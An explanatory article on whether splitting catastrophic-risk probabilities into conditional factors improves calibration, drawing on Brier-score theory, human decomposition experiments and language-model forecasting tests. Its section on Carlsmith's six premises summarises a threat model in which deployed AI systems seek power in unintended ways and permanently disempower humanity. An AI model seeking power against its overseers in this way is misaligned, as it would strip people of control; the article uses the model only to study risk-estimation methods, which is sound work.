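# Decomposing catastrophic-risk probabilities into factors, and whether it improves expert calibration

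## What a factored risk estimate is and what it means for it to be calibrated

A factored risk estimate is a probability of disaster obtained by splitting the route to the disaster into components, called factors, estimating each one separately and multiplying them to get a product estimate. Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident this way, multiplying the chance of an initial fault by the chance that each successive safety system then fails. Writers on AI risk have applied the same method to events that have never happened. There are no failure records for these events, so most of the factors come from expert judgement. The alternative is a direct or "holistic" estimate, in which an expert considers the whole question and gives a single probability.

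People split a risk estimate into factors partly because they hope several easier judgements will combine into a more accurate number than one hard judgement. They also do it for transparency, since a reader who sees the factors can find the one she disagrees with, even if splitting the estimate has not made it more accurate.

### Calculations that share the name "decomposition"

The word "decomposition" covers at least three different calculations, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

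A Fermi estimate multiplies several quantities to approximate an unknown one. For example, if 3 people each take 5 showers a week, and each shower lasts 8 minutes and uses 9 litres per minute, the family uses about 3 × 5 × 52 × 8 × 9 ≈ 56,000 litres a year for showers. The factors have units and can be larger than one, and if one of them is twice too high, so is the answer. The family can read the water meter to find out how wrong the estimate was.

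A chain of conditional probabilities looks similar on paper, but every factor is a chance between 0 and 1 and every factor after the first comes with a condition. For three events the chain rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

P(B given A) is the share of A-cases in which B also happens. Multiplying it by P(A) gives the share of all cases in which both happen, and multiplying again by P(C given A and B) gives the share in which all three happen. The events need not be independent, but the assessor has to judge each factor as if the earlier events had already occurred. Suppose a storm cuts the mains supply to a hospital in one year out of ten. The backup generator fails 2% of its routine tests, but it fails in 20% of these storms because they also flood the basement where it stands. The probability of a blackout in a given year is then 10% times 20%, or 2%.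 Using the failure rate from routine tests would give 0.2%, which is ten times too low.

Total-probability decomposition averages over cases:

P(C) = P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given not A) × P(not A)

A commuter is late 40% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time otherwise. If she thinks the probability of rain is 30%, her probability of being late is 19% (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1). This is a weighted average, so it must lie between 10% and 40%. In a chain of multiplied probabilities, by contrast, each added factor lowers the product or leaves it unchanged.

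Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) use the term "decomposition" more loosely in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They had a language model forecast three to five subquestions, then supplied those forecasts as background for the main question, but no formula combined the forecasts.

A whole risk model can also be mainly conjunctive ("and") or mainly disjunctive ("or"). *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a model as conjunctive if the disaster needs several conditions at once, so the disaster's probability cannot exceed that of any single condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of the conditions is enough, so the probability cannot be lower than that of any single condition. The page lists Nate Soares's account of the risk from artificial general intelligence as disjunctive and Joseph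 Carlsmith's account of power-seeking AI as conjunctive. It adds that both forms are simplifications, since real disasters can mix the two.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a useful example because Carlsmith wrote down every factor. He wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate how likely AI systems are to permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His premises concern what he calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power (scientific research, military strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and model with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would achieve. Each credence below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

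| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
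| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Both figures illustrate the method but are no guide to the size of the risk today. He called the original number "highly-unstable" and said his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

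The 5% is the probability of one route to the catastrophe, the one in which all the premises are true. Carlsmith notes that the catastrophe could also happen with a premise false, for instance if somebody built APS systems out of scientific curiosity when no strong incentive existed. His product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two for the other routes. This addition applies the law of total probability, since the chance of the catastrophe is the chance that it happens with all the premises true plus the chance that it happens with at least one false. The estimate excludes cases in which AI hands power to the wrong humans. There is a separate dispute over whether long chains also lead people to estimates that are too low, the alleged multiple-stage fallacy.

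The table lets readers who disagree with one credence replace it and recalculate the total. Carlsmith invites readers with other views on the pace of AI to do this with his first credence, and a reader who puts it at 90% and leaves the rest unchanged gets a total of 7.1%. Replying to critics under his forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he said part of his purpose was to let people engage with premises at a level of detail that is difficult with only an overall figure. His 2022 note revises the total but gives no new credences, so readers can't tell which ones changed. Very different changes of mind would lift the product above 10%, such as doubling the third credence from 40% to 80%, or raising the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46%.

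None of this bears on whether 5% was a good estimate. For that one needs a standard.

### Calibration, refinement and coverage

Probability estimates are usually judged by their calibration. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) describe calibration roughly as a match between the probabilities a forecaster reports and how often the events happen in the long run. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 20% chance, about one in five of them will happen.

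A range is an interval that should contain the true value with a stated chance. The equivalent of calibration for ranges is coverage, the share of them that contain the true value. If an engineer gives 90% ranges for a hundred quantities and 60 of the ranges contain the true value, her coverage is 60% and her ranges are too narrow. We can compute coverage for quantities we can measure, such as the height of a dam or the number of pump failures in a year. A range around a probability is harder to check because, as MacKay (2025) notes in *Who has the best probabilities?*, nobody ever learns the "true" probability of an event.

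Good calibration is compatible with knowing almost nothing. An expert could reach 90% coverage by making nine ranges out of ten absurdly wide and the tenth absurdly narrow. With event forecasts the same emptiness is possible, and the Brier score gives a way to measure it. To compute the score, take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the difference; then average over all forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some authors add up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

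Murphy split this score into three parts in 1973. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. Collect all the forecasts that have the same value p, and let q be the share of those events that happened. The average score in the group is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right vanishes only when p equals q. This also shows why a forecaster has no reason to shade her numbers: if she believes that the chance is q, she expects the best score from saying q. Now let w be each group's share of all forecasts and b the share of all events that happened. Averaging q(1 − q) over the groups gives b(1 − b) minus the weighted spread of the q's around b, and so

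Brier score = sum of w(p − q)² − sum of w(q − b)² + b(1 − b)

The three parts are calibration, refinement and uncertainty. Murphy called the first two reliability and resolution. The calibration term measures error, so smaller is better, and Merkle and Hartman remark that "miscalibration" would be a more apt name. Refinement increases as the forecaster better separates events that happen from events that do not. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are, so no forecaster can change it.

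Suppose it rains in a town on 100 out of 1,000 days, and three forecasters give the chance of rain each day. The first says 10% every day. The second picks out 200 risky days and says 40% for those and 2.5% for the other 800. It rains on 80 of the 200 risky days and 20 of the other 800. The third picks out the same 200 days but says 80% for them.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement | Uncertainty | Brier score |
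|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 40% or 2.5% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| 80% or 2.5% | 0.032 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0995 |

The forecaster who always says 10% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The overconfident forecaster can tell risky days from safe ones, yet she gets a worse Brier score than the one who always says 10%. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) states the general condition that a useful forecast has a Brier score below the uncertainty term, which means that its refinement exceeds its calibration error. The overconfident forecaster's problem is easier to fix because, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note, a statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but cannot improve refinement. Anyone with her record can read her "80%" as 40% and get a better score,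 but no such correction would make the constant 10% useful.

In practice, too, better calibration can accompany worse refinement. Among the language models that Bosse and colleagues tested on 1,499 forecasting questions, GPT-5 Mini had a slightly smaller calibration error than GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018) but less refinement (0.067 against 0.076), and its Brier score was worse (0.155 against 0.149). An experiment on splitting questions into factors should therefore report both calibration and refinement, because a procedure that merely pulled every forecast towards the base rate could improve calibration while discarding information.

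### Why one catastrophe cannot settle the question

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. With only one forecast, the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, so no probability in between can match it. Bosse and colleagues observe that, even for ordinary questions, distinguishing a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% forecast requires outcomes on many questions. By a rough calculation, it takes about ninety independent questions for a ten-point gap to equal two standard errors.

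If no catastrophe happens by 2070, Carlsmith's two totals, 5% and 10%, will get Brier scores of 0.0025 and 0.01. Both look excellent, and a forecast of zero would score even better. The probability of no catastrophe was 0.95 under the first forecast and 0.90 under the second, so someone who began with no preference between them should end up only 51% in favour of the lower one. A catastrophe would favour the 10% forecast by two to one, which is still weak evidence and would come too late to help.

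Breaking the forecast into factors does not remove the difficulty. Carlsmith's fifth credence is conditional on his first four premises, so unless those come true, nobody will observe whether the power-seeking spreads. He also says that he did not state the premises precisely enough for the kind of forecasting that prediction markets require.

Evidence about whether factoring improves calibration therefore has to come from questions whose answers are known or soon will be, such as quantities people can look up, political events a few months away, and equipment with a failure record. There are indirect ways to examine an estimate that nobody can score, but they do not measure its calibration. Brier scores on different kinds of question are not comparable either. MacKay argues that no fair comparison exists between scores on sets of events with different frequencies, and the reason is that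 the score's uncertainty term depends on the base rate. Someone who knows only the base rate scores 0.25 where half the events happen, 0.09 where one in ten does, and about 0.001 where one in a thousand does. The informative experiments give the same questions to people who factor them and people who do not, and compare the two groups' answers. How far their results extend to an unprecedented catastrophe remains a judgement, because the test questions differ from it in base rate, time horizon and available evidence.

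## Deciding whether to decompose: what controlled comparisons found

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared decomposed judgements with direct ones, usually by giving the same questions to two groups of people and checking both sets of answers against the truth. Whether decomposing helped depended on what people were estimating and how the researchers combined the parts. Most of the evidence concerns quantities calculated by multiplying the parts, and a few studies cover probabilities averaged over cases. Very little evidence covers multiplying a chain of probabilities, as estimates like Carlsmith's do.

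### Multiplying quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 business-school students up to five estimation problems each. One problem asked how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs used per Polaroid owner and the share of film that was colour. The researchers then combined these answers into one estimate. They scored every estimate by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and if the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both score 5.

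The three groups of students received slightly different instructions, which gave 13 comparisons. Decomposition did significantly better in nine and worse in one. On the Polaroid problem, the median error ratio fell from 21.1 to 2.1 in one group, from 10.2 to 7.0 in another and from 5.1 to 2.7 in the third. The benefit was largest where people knew least. Students' direct estimates of the number of families in the United States were already close, and decomposing barely changed them. When students estimated how many postcards Philadelphia schoolchildren had sent in for a chewing-gum contest, one group's direct answers were off by a median factor of 831. Decomposition reduced that to 148, a large improvement but still too inaccurate to be useful.

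Two of the researchers and a colleague had written the factors without knowing the true answers. In a side test, 11 students who made up their own factors did worse than 11 who received ready-made ones, but the difference was not significant. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, later trained people to build decompositions to check an answer they had been given. The trainees could do this, but a wrong fact in one factor could seriously bias the result.

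MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that decomposition helps only under certain conditions. People have little feel for very large numbers and tend to guess too low, so splitting such a number into familiar parts might help, while estimates of smaller or better-known numbers would have no such error to correct. They first re-examined a 1988 study by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, which used 16 almanac problems and measured uncertainty by how widely 45 people's estimates differed. On the six problems with wide disagreement and answers of more than seven digits, the median error ratio of the group's average estimate was about 99 for direct answers and 3 for decomposed ones. On five problems with smaller answers and more agreement, decomposition was slightly worse (2.3 against 1.8).

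MacGregor and Armstrong chose those dividing lines after the data had been collected, so the reanalysis could not confirm the rule it suggested. For a new experiment, they recruited 280 people through advertisements in a university newspaper and randomly assigned each to direct or decomposed versions of ten problems. The table gives the geometric means of the error ratios. The last column divides the direct ratio by the decomposed one, so a figure above 1 means decomposition helped.

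| Problem | True value | Direct | Decomposed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 19.9 |
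| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50.2 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |

Decomposition was more accurate on five of the six large problems, significantly so on three, and less accurate on three of the four small ones. The direction of the result fits the hypothesis, but the size of the benefit is less clear. MacGregor and Armstrong describe a roughly 20-fold improvement, a figure they got by subtracting one error ratio from the other and taking the median. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about 4-fold. They had also relaxed their definition of a large number from eight digits to seven after looking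 at the earlier studies, so the problem about the area of the United States, one of the two biggest successes, counted as large. Without it, the median improvement is 1.7-fold.

Decomposition failed on the immigrants problem, where no part was easier to estimate than the original quantity. People disagreed about each part as much as they did about the whole, and their median estimate of the US population was off by nearly a factor of two. MacGregor and Armstrong list three conditions for success: the target is hard to estimate directly, the parts have smaller proportional errors than the target, and the errors in the parts do not tend strongly in the same direction.

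The researchers suggest first asking the estimators how uncertain they are about the target. If they are very uncertain, the next step is to have about 20 people guess it, and to consider decomposing if the top quarter of the guesses average seven digits or more. The last step is to compare how widely people disagree about the target, about each part and about the recomposed answer, and to keep the direct estimate if it shows the least disagreement.

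An estimate of catastrophic risk easily passes the uncertainty test, but it is much less clear whether it passes the others. The chance that deployed power-seeking AI systems go on to disempower humanity may be no easier to judge than the overall risk. MacGregor and Armstrong note that very small numbers could also count as extreme, such as an American's chance of dying from botulism in the next year (about one in 100 million), but they didn't test any. The large gains came on quantities for which direct guesses were wrong by factors of 30 or 90. If the true risk is 5%, a direct guess can be too high by a factor of at most 20.

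### Whether the stated uncertainty gets better

MacGregor and Armstrong also asked people how likely each answer was to be within 10% of the truth. Those who answered directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, but 10.9% were. Those who decomposed expected 32.6%, but 9.0% were. Overconfidence thus fell from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points, a modest gain in calibration. The gain came entirely from lower confidence, since the share of close answers fell slightly. People seem to have realized how little they knew when they worked through several unfamiliar factors.

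Two studies from 1993 measured calibration more thoroughly, with conflicting results. In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people to describe their uncertainty about almanac quantities by giving five points on a probability distribution. Some did this for the quantity itself, some for factors the researchers chose, and some for factors of their own choosing. Decomposition had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's middle estimates or on the calibration of their distributions, and it made no difference who chose the factors.

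Decomposition did change the direction of the errors. People who answered directly tended to guess too low, and the true value was often above their 99th percentile, while people who decomposed tended to guess too high, and the true value was often below their 1st percentile. The quartiles that MacGregor and Armstrong published for their ten problems show the same reversal. The true value was above the upper quartile of the direct answers on four problems and below the lower quartile on none. For decomposed answers, it was below the lower quartile on three problems and above the upper quartile on none. Decomposing a quantity seems to replace one bias with another, and whether accuracy improves depends on which bias is larger for the question.

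Hora, Dodd and Hora, also in 1993, reported that decomposition made calibration much better. They used three target quantities and decomposed each in two ways. The conflict has several possible explanations.

The most plausible explanation is the size of the numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that all three of Hora's quantities had at least eight digits (one was the 1986 sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii) and that decomposition also made the estimates more accurate. If a direct guess is too low by a factor of 50, a distribution centred on it will miss the true value, and moving the centre closer to that value improves coverage even if the distribution gets no wider.

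The studies also gave participants different help, but this explains less of why their results conflict. Henrion and colleagues told participants the population of the United States, which many decompositions need and which MacGregor and Armstrong's participants often got wrong. That help should have favored decomposition, yet decomposition made no difference in Henrion's study.

Three quantities are also very few for measuring calibration, however many people answer. If 40 people give a range for each quantity, there are 120 ranges, but a shared misconception about one factor can make all 40 ranges for that quantity miss the true value, so the data are closer to three independent observations than to 120.

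Finally, the recomposed ranges may simply have been wider. Suppose an engineer always gives a range from a third of her best guess to three times it, both for a whole quantity and for each of its three factors. If she treats the factors as independent and their uncertainty as bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, her recomposed range extends by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, in each direction. Now suppose her direct ranges contain the truth half the time. If decomposing leaves her best guesses exactly as inaccurate as before, the wider ranges will contain the truth about 76% of the time. Her coverage improves because she expresses more uncertainty, which is useful if her ranges were too narrow, but she knows no more about the quantity.

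In Henrion's results, surprises moved from the top end of the distribution to the bottom. Widening alone doesn't seem to explain this, because a wider distribution makes surprises rarer at both ends. Hora's coverage figure alone can't distinguish wider ranges from better-centred ones. That would require comparing the widths as well, or using a score that penalises width. The two studies support the claim that decomposition can improve calibration when it corrects a badly misplaced direct guess, but they give no good reason to expect improvement in general.

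### Probabilities of events

The closest human test of multiplying a chain of probabilities is a small study by Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), *The consistency, coherence and calibration*. It collected forecasts of real events from 36 people. Participants forecast compound events directly, such as two things both happening, and also gave the separate and conditional probabilities from which the researchers could calculate forecasts of the same events.

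The recomposed forecasts were no better than the direct ones in calibration or refinement. People's direct forecasts of compound events were also about as good as their direct forecasts of simple ones, which undermines the usual reason for decomposing, that compound questions are too hard to judge whole. People whose probabilities followed the rules of probability more closely were not much better calibrated. The participants were untrained, and a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest benefit, but there should have been some sign of a large improvement in calibration.

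Anyone who pools a panel's answers must also choose whether to average each factor across experts before multiplying, or to multiply each expert's factors before averaging. The order makes no difference with geometric means, but it can matter a great deal with ordinary averages. Suppose one expert puts two factors at 10% and 90%, and another puts them at 90% and 10%. Each expert's factors multiply to 9%, so averaging the products gives 9%. Averaging the factors first gives 50% for each factor, and a product of 25%.

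Results are more encouraging for total-probability decomposition. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) report two experiments in which graduate business students assessed 32 general-knowledge questions. Students gave some probabilities directly. For other assessments, they considered a related event, estimated how likely it was, and gave one probability assuming it was true and another assuming it was false. The researchers then averaged these two probabilities, weighted by the probability of the related event. They measured reliability by giving the questionnaire again, and accuracy with a quadratic score like the Brier score. The recomposed probabilities were more reliable and more accurate than the direct ones. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which cancels some random error and moderates answers that are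 too extreme.

An earlier experiment found no such advantage. In *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, Burns and Pearl (1980) asked 107 engineering undergraduates yes-or-no questions about themselves, such as whether they had blue eyes and whether their mothers did, and then paid 58 graduate students to estimate the proportions. For each of 12 cause-and-effect pairs of questions, half the graduate students estimated how common the cause was and how often the effect occurred with and without it. The other half did the reverse, starting from the effect. Burns and Pearl could then calculate each half's probabilities from the other half's answers and compare them with the direct estimates.

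The direct and calculated estimates were about equally accurate. Among 48 comparisons of conditional probabilities, nine showed a significant difference, and the calculated estimate was better in five of those. Burns and Pearl calculated their estimates with Bayes' theorem, which reverses a conditional probability by dividing one product by a sum of products. That involves more than averaging, so the cancellation that Kleinmuntz and colleagues describe need not occur. Estimating how many students have blue eyes may also be easy enough that people do well when they answer directly.

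People given the right formula do not always benefit from it. Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1984), in *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems*, gave college students problems that required combining specific evidence with an event's background frequency, which people often ignore. Students who only listed the relevant factors did no better than a control group. Students who received a step-by-step calculation did much better on one problem and no better on the other. A tutorial helped most, but even then only 42% of answers to the first problem and 31% to the second came within ten percentage points of the correct answer.

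### Why averaging can help when multiplying does not

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer supplied the theory behind the total-probability result in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988). They borrowed a model from psychological testing, in which a stated probability is an underlying judgement plus random error. This error makes a person give different answers to the same question on different days. They derived the error in the recomposed estimate from the errors in its parts and compared it with the error in a direct estimate.

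The idea is easiest to see if every stated probability has an independent random error with the same standard deviation, s. Write r for P(A), a for P(C given A) and b for P(C given not A). The recomposed estimate of P(C) is ra + (1 − r)b, and the variance of its random error is approximately

s² × [r² + (1 − r)² + (a − b)²]

The variance of a direct estimate is s², so decomposition reduces random error whenever the bracket is less than 1. The first two terms come from the errors in a and b, each shrunk by its weight in the average. The third comes from the error in r, which matters only to the extent that a and b differ.

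Suppose A has a 50% chance, and C has a 60% chance if A happens and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The bracket is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.54, and the standard deviation of the error falls by about a quarter. But if A has a 90% chance, and C has a 90% chance if A happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't, the bracket is 1.46 and the standard deviation grows by about a fifth. The best conditioning event for reducing noise is therefore one that has a probability near 50% and changes the probability of C only moderately.

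Averaging judgements cannot remove a mistake they all share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found that averaging 30 answers from the same language model to a Fermi problem typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, because the model made nearly the same mistake every time.

In a multiplied chain the proportional errors accumulate. If the factors p₁ to pₙ have independent random errors with standard deviations s₁ to sₙ, the proportional error of the product has a variance of approximately

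(s₁/p₁)² + (s₂/p₂)² + … + (sₙ/pₙ)²

An average includes only a fraction of each error because its weights add up to one, whereas a product includes the full proportional error of each factor. If each of six factors has a random error of 20% of its value, their product has a random error of about 49%.

The product can still look precise if its error is measured in percentage points. Two factors of 50%, each ± 10 points, have a product of 25% ± 7 points. The error is smaller in points but has grown from 20% to 28% of the estimate. This relative error matters more for a rare catastrophe, because an error of a few percentage points could turn a one-in-a-thousand risk into a one-in-thirty risk.

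The formula also implies that a chain of n equally uncertain factors has less proportional random error than a direct estimate only if each factor's error is smaller than the direct estimate's error divided by √n. With two factors, each factor's error must be below 71% of the direct estimate's. With six, as in Carlsmith's estimate, it must be below 41%. These thresholds quantify MacGregor and Armstrong's condition that the parts be easier to estimate than the whole, and they get stricter as the chain gets longer. The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If an assessor instead puts all six factors 10% too low, the product is 47% too low.

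An assessor who finds one factor in a chain especially hard to judge can split it into cases, judge each case, and use the average as that factor's value in the product. Kleinmuntz and colleagues' evidence applies to this step but not to the multiplication that follows.

### Tests with language models

Language models make large comparisons easier to run, and several of the recent tests use them. For their subquestion experiment, Bosse and colleagues drew 500 questions at random from their set of 1,499, most of them about politics, economics and law. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast each main question twice, once with the ordinary research and once with the subquestion research and forecasts added.

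| | Without subquestions | With subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Refinement (higher is better) | 0.091 | 0.083 |

The Brier score improved because calibration improved by more than refinement worsened. Over the full question set, all the models that Bosse and colleagues tested leaned towards "yes", with average forecasts between 37% and 42% when only about 29% of the answers were yes. A simple statistical correction would reduce a lean like that without subquestions, so it would have been useful to test one as a third arm.

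The evidence for an overall gain is moderate. Bosse and colleagues call the gain significant, but the 95% intervals for the two Brier scores overlap widely (0.122 to 0.161 and 0.115 to 0.149). The version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of random resamplings of the data. That version also used more research, most of it done two days later, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from splitting the question. No one multiplied the subforecasts, so the result has little bearing on estimates made by multiplying probabilities.

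niplav (2024), a forecasting writer, tested multiplied chains by having GPT-4 answer 100 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus in two ways. In one, it gave only a probability. In the other, it listed conditions that were jointly necessary and sufficient for a "yes", estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied the results. The chains did better, although niplav had expected them to do worse because critics had argued that they push probabilities too close to zero. The average log score, which is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened, was −0.439 for the direct answers and −0.206 for the chains, where zero is perfect. If those are natural logarithms, the typical probability GPT-4 gave the true outcome rose from 64% to 81%.

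That is a large difference, but the comparison was uneven because the direct prompt forbade any reasoning, and language models often do better when they can reason before answering. niplav thinks this is the likely explanation, and that multiplying may push forecasts towards zero while the extra reasoning more than makes up for it. A better control would let the model reason freely without telling it to decompose, and niplav put the chance that this would beat the multiplied chains at 55%. The mix of questions may also have mattered. Bosse and colleagues put the share of Metaculus questions that resolve "yes" at about 30%, and on a set like that, a method that lowers every forecast can score better even if it adds no insight.

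In experiments with people, decomposition is also confounded with effort, because someone who has to estimate six factors will usually spend longer on the question than someone who writes down one number. A fair test would give both groups the same time and information.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, removed some of these problems by using constructed questions with exact answers and getting each judgement in a separate conversation. A typical question describes reports about a claim and the past accuracy of the sources. The model estimates the probability that the claim is true, the probability that a source is careful, and the probability of the claim if the source is careful and if it is careless. Potash could then compare the model's direct answer with the one calculated from its other estimates using the law of total probability, and compare both with the correct answer.

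He measured error in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.5 in log-odds is about 12 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave nearly the same answer with and without decomposition. For the other five models, the table shows the average error in cases where the two answers differed by more than 0.5.

| Model | Cases | Error of direct answer | Error of recomposed answer |
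|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 |

Decomposing helped Gemini and hurt DeepSeek and Haiku, on the same kinds of question and with the same formula. DeepSeek had trouble mainly with judging how likely each case was, rather than with judging the claim within a case. The sample for each model was small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern makes it unlikely that decomposition helps every judge or hurts every judge. Potash also found that, in all seven models, the direct answer tended to be less accurate when it was further from the decomposed one. An estimator who makes both estimates can therefore treat a large gap as a warning, even if she can't tell which estimate is wrong.

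### The comparison that is missing

Lawrence and colleagues reviewed research on forecasting by judgement in 2006 and found, to their surprise, only a few cases in which researchers had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes them at length. The successes they cite involve time series such as sales figures. People did better when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately, or judged the effects of several special events one at a time. Many other proposals rested on what they call "an act of faith", or on the fact that decomposition leaves an audit trail. They also cite Goodwin and Wright's warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar or harder to think about than the whole, or when the number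 of judgements tires people out.

The forum review points out that splitting a time series is very different from multiplying the probabilities of events, and it proposes a small experiment to fill the gap in the evidence. The author made the review's title less critical of decomposition after a commenter objected that the evidence against the method was as weak as the evidence for it.

Forecasting tournaments have not settled the question either. The standard advice for people who want to become superforecasters, those with the best tournament records, is to break a hard question into tractable parts, or "Fermi-ize" it. But the advice also includes other habits, such as starting from base rates and updating often, and no trial appears to have tested decomposition by itself.

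The participants in these experiments were mostly students, the chains of probabilities were short, and the events were seldom rare. In an experiment closer to catastrophic risk, experts in a field would estimate a chain of several conditional probabilities and multiply them. Researchers would then compare the products with direct estimates by similar experts who had spent just as long on the question. Scoring the estimates would require a large number of rare events, which may be why nobody seems to have run such an experiment. If each event had a 1% chance, only about ten in a thousand independent events would happen.

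## Choosing the factors and assessing each one given the earlier ones

Two people with the same beliefs can split a risk into different factors, assess each one honestly and arrive at different overall probabilities. Even with sensible factors, the overall probability will be wrong if an assessor judges the later ones as though the earlier ones had not happened. Psychologists have run experiments on how the choice of factors affects estimates since the 1970s. There is less evidence about how people judge the later factors, and much of the debate about this concerns one failed election forecast.

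### How the list changes the answer

Engineers often draw the ways a system can fail as a fault tree, a diagram whose branches lead from the failure to its possible causes. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment in 1978 that used a fault tree for a car that won't start. One group saw six named causes and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named causes removed. Everyone estimated how often the cause would fall under each branch. Removing a cause from the diagram doesn't make it rarer, so people with the shorter trees should have added its share to "all other problems".

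| Cause | Full tree | Tree without starter, ignition and vandalism | Tree without battery, fuel and other engine faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | |
| Starting system | 19.5% | | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | |
| Ignition | 14.4% | | 34.3% |
| Other engine faults | 7.6% | 11.6% | |
| Vandalism | 5.1% | | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

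People moved about a sixth of the omitted causes' probability to "all other problems" in one of the shorter trees, and a little over a quarter in the other. They spread most of the rest over the causes still listed. Car mechanics were insensitive to the omissions too, so even a specialist reviewing a risk estimate can mistake a tree with half its branches missing for a complete one.

In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed a partial explanation: people start by giving every listed possibility an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities, an effect Fox and Clemen call partition dependence. They found it in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

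Equal shares can't fully explain the fault-tree result, though. Each of the shorter trees had four branches, so an equal share was 25%. People assigned less than that to "all other problems", when they should have assigned far more. They must also have failed to think of the missing causes.

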